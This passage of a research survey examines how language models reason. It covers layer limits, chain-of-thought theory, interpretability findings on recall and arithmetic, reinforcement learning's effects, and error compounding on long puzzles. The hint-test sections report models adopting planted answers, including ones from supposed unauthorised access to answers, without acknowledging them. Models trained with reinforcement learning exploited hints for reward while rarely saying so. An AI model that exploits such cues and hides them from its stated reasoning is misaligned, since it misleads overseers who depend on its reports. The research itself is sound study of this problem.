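Many of the failures in the last section came from models that had thinking mode off or at its minimum, or that had to put the answer on the first line. Such a model must answer in one pass or very few, and a pass has the same number of stages for a hard question as for an easy one. Some inferences must therefore need more steps than the model can complete before it answers. Theorists have proved roughly where the limit lies for very long inputs. For ordinary questions, the better evidence comes from researchers who have examined models' internal computations while they answer.

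### Layers and dependent steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and updates these vectors in a fixed series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there:

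h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's vector after layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A step that uses an earlier result has to come later in the model's stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers. A longer prompt gives it more vectors to update in parallel but doesn't add layers.

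A model with 32 layers isn't limited to 32 inferences. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times, and you have a written list of the shuffles. You could find where the first cup ended up by following it through the list, in a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. Five hundred helpers could do it faster if each of them combined two neighbouring shuffles into one, then half of them combined the results, and so on. After ten rounds, only one combined shuffle would be left. A million shuffles would take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as shuffles are added, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

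### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved an upper limit on what a single pass can compute. They assume that every number inside the transformer has O(log n) bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. This is enough to point to any position in the text, but too little to pack a long text into one vector. Under that assumption, they show that

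transformers without written steps ⊆ TC⁰.

TC⁰ is a class of problems that can be solved by certain circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, and the longest path through the network has to stay the same length as n grows. Many processors working at once can therefore solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds.

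Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that lie outside TC⁰ if some standard but unproved conjectures are true, including solving systems of linear equations exactly, planning, and deciding whether a set of simple if–then rules can all be true at once. If so, no transformer of this kind could solve these problems in a single pass for inputs of every length.

The picture changes once the transformer can write intermediate steps and read them back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that

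SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

The left side stands for the problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, with no restriction on how long the path through the circuit is. The right side stands for the problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if it first writes about T(n) tokens. (The other two terms mean that the size of its vectors grows like log n and that its numbers have a fixed number of bits.)

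In the proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate per token. Suppose the circuit computes "(not x) and y", where x is 0 and y is 1. The transformer first writes the value of "not x", which is 1. In the next pass, attention retrieves that 1 and the value of y from the text, the feed-forward part combines them, and the transformer writes 1. Each pass starts at the first layer with all the earlier results available, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain.

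A transformer gains little from writing a very short chain of thought. If it writes only log₂ n bits for an input of length n, there are only n possible chains, and a parallel computation could try them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, whereas a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems.

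Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on problems including the cup puzzle. The transformers solved the cup puzzle with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. The researchers also checked whether the written steps helped only by giving the transformers more to learn from. They trained transformers to output the running result at every position, without letting them read those outputs back. This worked reasonably well for addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, but not for the cup puzzle.

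What the model writes also matters. In an experiment cited by Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write a row of dots as long as the working would have been. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it extra passes but recorded no intermediate results.

### What the theorems leave open

These results don't settle whether a given model can answer a given question. The limits on a single pass apply to inputs that grow without bound and to solutions that are always right. For questions up to some fixed length, a large enough transformer could store every answer, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that small cases may be easy. The theorem about written steps shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them, because Li and colleagues construct the parameters by hand and may use different ones for each input length.

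The way people solve a problem is also a poor guide to whether it needs serial steps. A short formula solves the muddy children puzzle, even though the puzzle seems to require one round of elimination after another. Long multiplication looks serial too, but it is in TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't rule out multiplying long numbers exactly in a single pass. Adding two numbers is easier still, so when a model adds wrongly in a single pass, the cause is probably what it learned in training rather than its number of layers.

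### From Dallas to Austin

What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? If you don't have the answer stored, you first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both steps are recall, but the second depends on the first. You could also reach the same answer by associating Dallas with Austin, because the names often occur together.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the question as an unfinished sentence, and the next word it wrote was "Austin". To trace how, they built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers. A feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. They then worked out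 how the features influenced one another on this prompt.

They found both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A shortcut also contributed to this answer. So a model may use both recall and inference to answer a single question.

Because the stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, the researchers tested their account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

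The last result is the most informative because a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The second step must have used whichever state the model was representing at that point, so the model was taking two dependent steps rather than recalling a memorised pair.

In a similar test, researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had the model say which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

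Models can also plan a word well before they write it. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features altered the final word, but only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

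We know much less about how often any of this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Their examples establish that a model can perform two dependent steps in a single pass. Larger models may well manage more, but we can't learn that from a study of Haiku.

### Adding without carrying

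When you add 36 and 59 on paper, you add the 6 and the 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku instead combines the results of two computations, neither of which gives the exact answer alone. One estimates the size of the sum and arrives at about 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give a 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct sum.

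(When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's accounts of addition.)

The model also uses the feature for a 6 and a 9 outside sums. The feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998.

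Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mixture in four pretrained models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, so they could not write out any working. The researchers copied internal values from one problem into another to find which parts of the model affected the answer. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for most of its performance on each operation.

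Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more probable. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three rules. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of some kind.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covered fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the correct answer. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from its training, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested. The models therefore seem to have relied on such rules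 from early on, rather than replacing some other method with them.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this is neither an algorithm nor memorisation. The models certainly aren't recalling individual answers. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a single neuron's rule applies to many problems. The answer also changes when either number changes, which is the test for derivation. The models have memorised the rules, much as a child memorises the sums of single digits before learning to add longer numbers.

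The mixture is still a weak form of computation. The rules mostly operate in parallel, so this isn't sustained inference, and they aren't guaranteed to pick out the right number for a new pair. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it had enough relevant rules, but on average they supported the correct answer slightly less than in the problems it got right.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the rule categories themselves, so a model may divide the rules differently. The models they studied also treat numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

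### One direction for reasoning

If recall and reasoning were separate modes, a model might have an internal switch between them. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim to have found something like this switch in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2.

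They collected questions that seem to need reasoning, such as school mathematics, and questions that seem to need memory, such as the capital of a country. For each question, they recorded the model's vector at the last token, just before it started to answer. They averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean h(reasoning questions) − mean h(memory questions).

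The result, r, is a direction in the vector space, and a question's score is its vector's position along r. These scores separated the two groups in all four families, in English and Chinese, and across several subjects. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in one large test required. The ratings correlated with the scores at 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral.

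They then added a multiple of r to the models' vectors on reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple of r on memory questions. They report that all four model families improved on both kinds of question, which suggests that the direction has some effect on how the models answer. But the experimenters chose whether to add or subtract based on the question's group, so the models didn't have to work out which approach each question needed.

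A more basic problem is that the labels describe the questions, not how a model answers them. A school mathematics problem counts as reasoning even if the model recalls the answer word for word, and Huang and colleagues found that a small model's accuracy depended on whether it had seen the problem. The direction may therefore indicate the kind of question the model received. To show that it separates recall from reasoning, researchers would need problems on the same subject and in similar wording, some of which the model had memorised and some of which it hadn't.

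*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. Nabi used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions, half from mathematics tests and half from factual quizzes. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a program that used only which words occurred in each question classified 96% correctly. Nabi had already removed most of the differences in length, because length alone had classified about 96.5% correctly in an earlier version of the test.

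Nabi also compared the original model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A direction still separated the questions almost perfectly in the trained version, but it differed from the original one. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. So a direction that researchers find before training may be out of date afterwards, even if the model still represents the distinction.

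Nabi studied one small model and didn't test whether changing the direction affects its answers. The result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' steering experiments, which are better evidence for their claim than the separation of the questions. But it does show that the separation proves little, since a count of words can separate the questions nearly as well.

### Many routes from few steps

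Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that the two are ends of a spectrum. The difference, in their account, is how much of the preceding text the next token depends on. If a few recent tokens determine what can come next, a model can learn each short transition and chain them together in new ways. If the next token depends on a long stretch of text, the model will rarely have seen that exact text in training and has to rely on overall resemblance to what it has seen.

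Suppose a solution has ten stages, each with three possible states, and any state can lead to any state in the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes through the stages but only 9 × 9 = 81 transitions. A model that has learned the 81 transitions can follow all 59,049 routes, including those that never occurred in its training data. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random training examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the routes is at most

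|E| / ε,

where |E| is the number of transitions. Covering 95% of the routes here would take at most 1,620 examples. When the researchers trained transformers on artificial data of this kind, the number of examples they needed rose in proportion to the number of transitions, at roughly seven for each.

This explains how a system that learns by imitation could solve problems it has never seen, but only if each written step contains what the next one needs. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version answered directly. A second wrote down the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", but not their results. A third wrote the new equation after every operation, so once it had written 2x + 13 = 33, it no longer needed anything before that.

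The version that answered directly was right 56.4% of the time, the version that wrote only the operations 58.7%, and the version that wrote each new equation 97.3%. Writing only the operations barely helped because the model still had to work out each new equation internally. This fits the proof by Li and colleagues, in which every written token is the result of a step.

Relying on written results can make a model more vulnerable to errors in its working. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which a careful solver could undo. The version that wrote every equation then did worse than the one that wrote only operations, because it tended to carry its errors forward. The operations-only version depended so little on its written working that the random operations harmed it less.

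In a second experiment, the task was to predict where a character in a story would look for an object that someone else had moved. A model that retold the story line by line, noting what each line changed, got 43.8% right using about 650 tokens. A model that also wrote out where everything was, and who believed what, after each line got 86.6% right using about 850. A model that picked out only the key sentences got 69.4% right using 38. The content of the text evidently mattered more than its length.

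Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models work in short steps on ordinary problems by having Qwen3-14B write out its reasoning with access to only the question and the most recent part of its own text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens, although its correct solutions usually ran to about 1,000. To reach the same level, it needed 400 tokens on MATH-500 and 900 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random instead of the most recent ones, it reached 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy on the three sets, respectively.

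Most steps on these tests therefore depend mainly on the question and on what the model has just written. But the account fits some kinds of reasoning badly. Detecting that a statement on page 40 contradicts one on page 2 can take careful inference, yet this scale would place it towards pattern recognition because it depends on a great deal of text. A model could do such a task in short steps by copying the earlier statement into its recent text, provided it identified the statement as relevant in time.

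## What do written reasoning and reinforcement learning add?

A model can write out steps that its answer doesn't depend on. On easy questions, reasoning models can often give the answer before they have written much. On hard ones, they usually need the written steps, though these may leave out things that influenced the answer. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. There is some evidence that longer training does more than that.

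### Cutting the text short

One way to test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought is to cut the text off partway and make the model answer immediately. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* with three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They tested the models in 11 languages on 250 school mathematics problems and a much harder set from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition.

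With none of its reasoning to read, the largest model still solved about a fifth of the school problems at the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. To measure how often the models were right before the answer appeared in their text, the researchers computed

∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr,

where a(r) is the accuracy when the model can read a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of correctly solved problems whose answer already appears in that part. In English, the smallest model scored 0.38 on the school problems and 0.03 on AIME. The largest scored 0.53 and 0.06.

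This score overstates how much the models work out internally. Suppose a baker makes 36 rolls in the morning and a third as many in the afternoon, and the question is how many she makes in all. Once the text gives 12 for the afternoon, the model only has to add 36 and 12, but it still gets full credit for the answer because the total hasn't appeared yet. The results with no reasoning text don't have this problem. Scores on AIME are also lower because the models solve fewer of its problems to begin with.

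Recall could explain some of the early answers. Liu and colleagues took school problems that a model had solved without any reasoning and changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the old answer to 27–32% of the changed problems when they answered directly, and to 16–25% when they could write new reasoning. Both ranges slightly overstate recall, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the changed problems. The test counted only matches with the old answer, so it doesn't show whether the other answers were right.

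In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations while it is still writing. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model once a probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, but only up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of what these models write on easy questions is therefore not needed to get the answer.

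### Wrong steps and swapped steps

Researchers can also corrupt the text without shortening it. When Lanham and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to Claude models' reasoning, the effect on the answers varied widely by task. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its text more than smaller and larger models in the same family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The smallest models may have been unable to use the steps, while the largest may not have needed them, so low dependence can be a sign of ability.

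A more drastic method is to corrupt the text during training. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the group trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the path it found. For some models, the researchers replaced each record with one from a different maze. Models trained only on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched records.

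A search through one maze contains no results that help solve another. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of the pattern's meaning. That can't fully explain every task, because Nadgir and colleagues' equation solver needed to write out each new equation to become reliable. But the maze experiments show that a model can produce good answers alongside a chain of thought that doesn't derive them.

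### Planted hints

In a hint test, the researcher records the model's answer to a question, then asks again with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

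Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. There were 10,276 switches to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

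| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Apparently, the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for their answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge and 39% in the earlier study, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possibly a newer version of the model. These rates therefore depend heavily on how the researcher words the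 hint and what counts as acknowledging it.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only reordered the options to put the wrong answer first. Models switched to that answer 186 times. If about as many switches in the table's first row happened by chance, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases and more than 40% of those without an acknowledgement.

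Users may see the hint mentioned less often than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. By the same count, GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and 0% of its final answers.

### Should anyone read the text as thought?

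*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

Kambhampati and colleagues think this is a mistake. Developers usually reward the final answer and ignore the text before it, so nothing in training requires the steps to be valid. When the group applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on swapped maze records, the model found more correct paths, but its records remained almost entirely invalid. Length is also a poor guide to effort. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long records when the start and the goal lay in open space with no walls. The text can mislead people too. In one of the group's studies, participants who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the reasoning or a summary of it.

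They propose thinking of the text as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model learns to write some text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Nothing in this inequality requires A to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues would base trust on checking the solution.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives the main reply. METR, which evaluates AI models, accepts that chains of thought leave things out, but considers it unnecessary for them to report every step. It compares the text to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task needs memory or planning. Hint tests are weak evidence about chains of thought on such tasks, because a model can adopt a planted answer without working anything out.

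The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The added text can raise the chance of success by containing correct intermediate results, as when a transformer tracks the shuffled cups. A reader can learn from these results even if the text omits other influences on the answer. The sharper disagreement is about phrases such as "wait" and "aha", which Kambhampati and colleagues consider imitations of how people write. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and apparent realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the predicted answer. This is evidence that these phrases often accompany real changes in the computation, at least in the two models they studied.

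### Where the procedure comes from

Even when the answer does depend on the steps, the model may have learned the sequence of steps from its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with small models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN.

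The training data covered three of the four ways to combine two operations: replace twice, replace then move, and move then replace. On new strings with these combinations, the models got the whole chain right every time. On the fourth combination, moving twice, they got it right 0.01% of the time. They always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong. In training, whenever the first operation was a move, the second was a replacement, and the models apparently followed that pattern.

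The opposite error also occurred. Models trained only on replace-then-move gave the right answer to every move-then-replace problem but wrote the wrong intermediate step each time. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could follow the procedure they were trained on and still get the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that bounds a model's expected error on test problems by the sum of its training error, a small sampling term, and 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible error and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. The theorem adds little here because, if the two sets of problems have nothing in common, Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds 2B, while the error can't exceed B.

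The experiment is better evidence, but its scope is narrow. These models never saw one particular move follow another, whereas a large model's training data contains a huge variety of procedures. Nadgir and colleagues' theorem about recombining short steps also assumes that training has covered each transition. The models quickly learned the missing combination when fine-tuned on data in which about 0.015% of the examples showed it. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends when fine-tuned on the same kind of puzzle.

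Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of models trained on ordinary text back to documents in their pretraining data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a given document had been given more or less weight in training. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 2.5 billion tokens of that data.

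For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions relied on mostly different documents. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence many questions of one type and often demonstrated the method with a formula or code. So the models seem to have recalled the facts but computed the slopes, using a procedure learned from other examples. This is compatible with template matching, since the formula fits every slope question. The analysis covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so some answers may have been in the rest.

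### Many attempts at the same problem

If pretraining supplies the procedures, reinforcement learning might add new ones or just make the model choose the right one more often. Researchers usually try to tell these possibilities apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the model's expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

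Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 40% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

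Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and let both versions write out their reasoning. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

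With enough attempts, a model can also guess a number correctly. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is even less likely because the code has to pass a set of tests.

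The original model was also likely to write the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is thin because it covers only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its original at every number of attempts, so this method did extend what the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, selects among abilities the model already has. That can still be a large improvement, because a user who can't check the answers has no way to pick the one correct solution out of 128.

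### Rewards unrelated to the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found more striking evidence for selection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29 points, and rewarding wrong answers by about 24. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something already in the model. The researchers point to the model's habit of writing solutions as code, which became more common during training. Llama and OLMo models generally didn't benefit in the same way.

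*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers contamination as another explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could complete more than half of the problems word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall solutions, and such gains are poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

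Contamination could also have affected Yue and colleagues' results. If an original model had memorised a solution but rarely produced it, the solution would probably appear in at least one of many attempts, and the model's pass@k score would rise as if it had reasoned its way there. But the researchers found the same pattern in programming and with Llama 3.1 8B, so contamination is unlikely to explain everything.

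### Longer and different training

In other experiments, reinforcement learning has gone beyond selection. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the original at many values of k and solved some tasks that the original failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities.

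A model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. For long problems, it also becomes harder to distinguish selecting existing abilities from creating new ones. If a solution has ten steps and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 98%, the chance of a complete solution rises from about 3% to 82%. With 100 attempts, the original model would still solve the problem 94% of the time, so pass@k would show little difference. If the solution has 100 steps, the trained model succeeds about 13% of the time, while the original would need around three thousand trillion attempts on average to succeed once. Training only made familiar steps more reliable, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

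All these comparisons involve fairly small open models. Outside researchers can't repeat them on the strongest Claude or GPT models, because the developers don't release the versions from before reinforcement learning.

### What changes inside the model

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for the effects of reinforcement learning in models' activations. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list every position with its best moves. After training, the models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and the setup. Before training, they did so 0.4% to 8% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format.

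The researchers then trained probes on the largest Qwen model's activations before and after reinforcement learning. Even before it, the probes identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed with perfect accuracy. They were less accurate on strategic facts, such as whether a player had to block, and on which positions were rotations or reflections of each other. Reinforcement learning changed none of the scores by more than 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it made the stage of the game more prominent in a middle layer, where positions from different stages were separated about 8.5 times as strongly by the researchers' measure.

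The models' behaviour also suggested that they had not learned some of the game's structure. They chose corresponding moves in rotated or reflected versions of the same position only about 57% of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was presented as a text drawing rather than described in sentences.

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning made the models rely more on information already in the prompt and gave them no new strategic concepts. This fits Yue and colleagues' account, but the evidence has a major gap. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If training taught the models to work out a threat in their chain of thought, these measurements would have missed it.

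## How long a chain of inference can models keep up?

How long a chain of inference a model can keep up depends on how often it gets a step wrong and whether anything catches the mistake. In 2025, the best reasoning models could carry out hundreds to thousands of simple steps in one response if the prompt supplied the plan, but on some puzzles they went wrong within a dozen moves. A system that gives a model one step at a time and takes a vote on each step has completed more than a million steps without an error.

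### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, and the length it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
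| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete a chain about ten times as long, though the same gain looks tiny on a test of single questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests therefore hide much of the progress in newer models.

Real models break the formula's assumptions. A model will get further than the formula predicts if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and less far if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

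### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment on long chains is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks sit on one of three pegs in order of size. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

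The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a long chain of thought. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking versions did clearly better. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both, though the thinking versions reached zero at larger sizes. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini also fell to zero on large puzzles.

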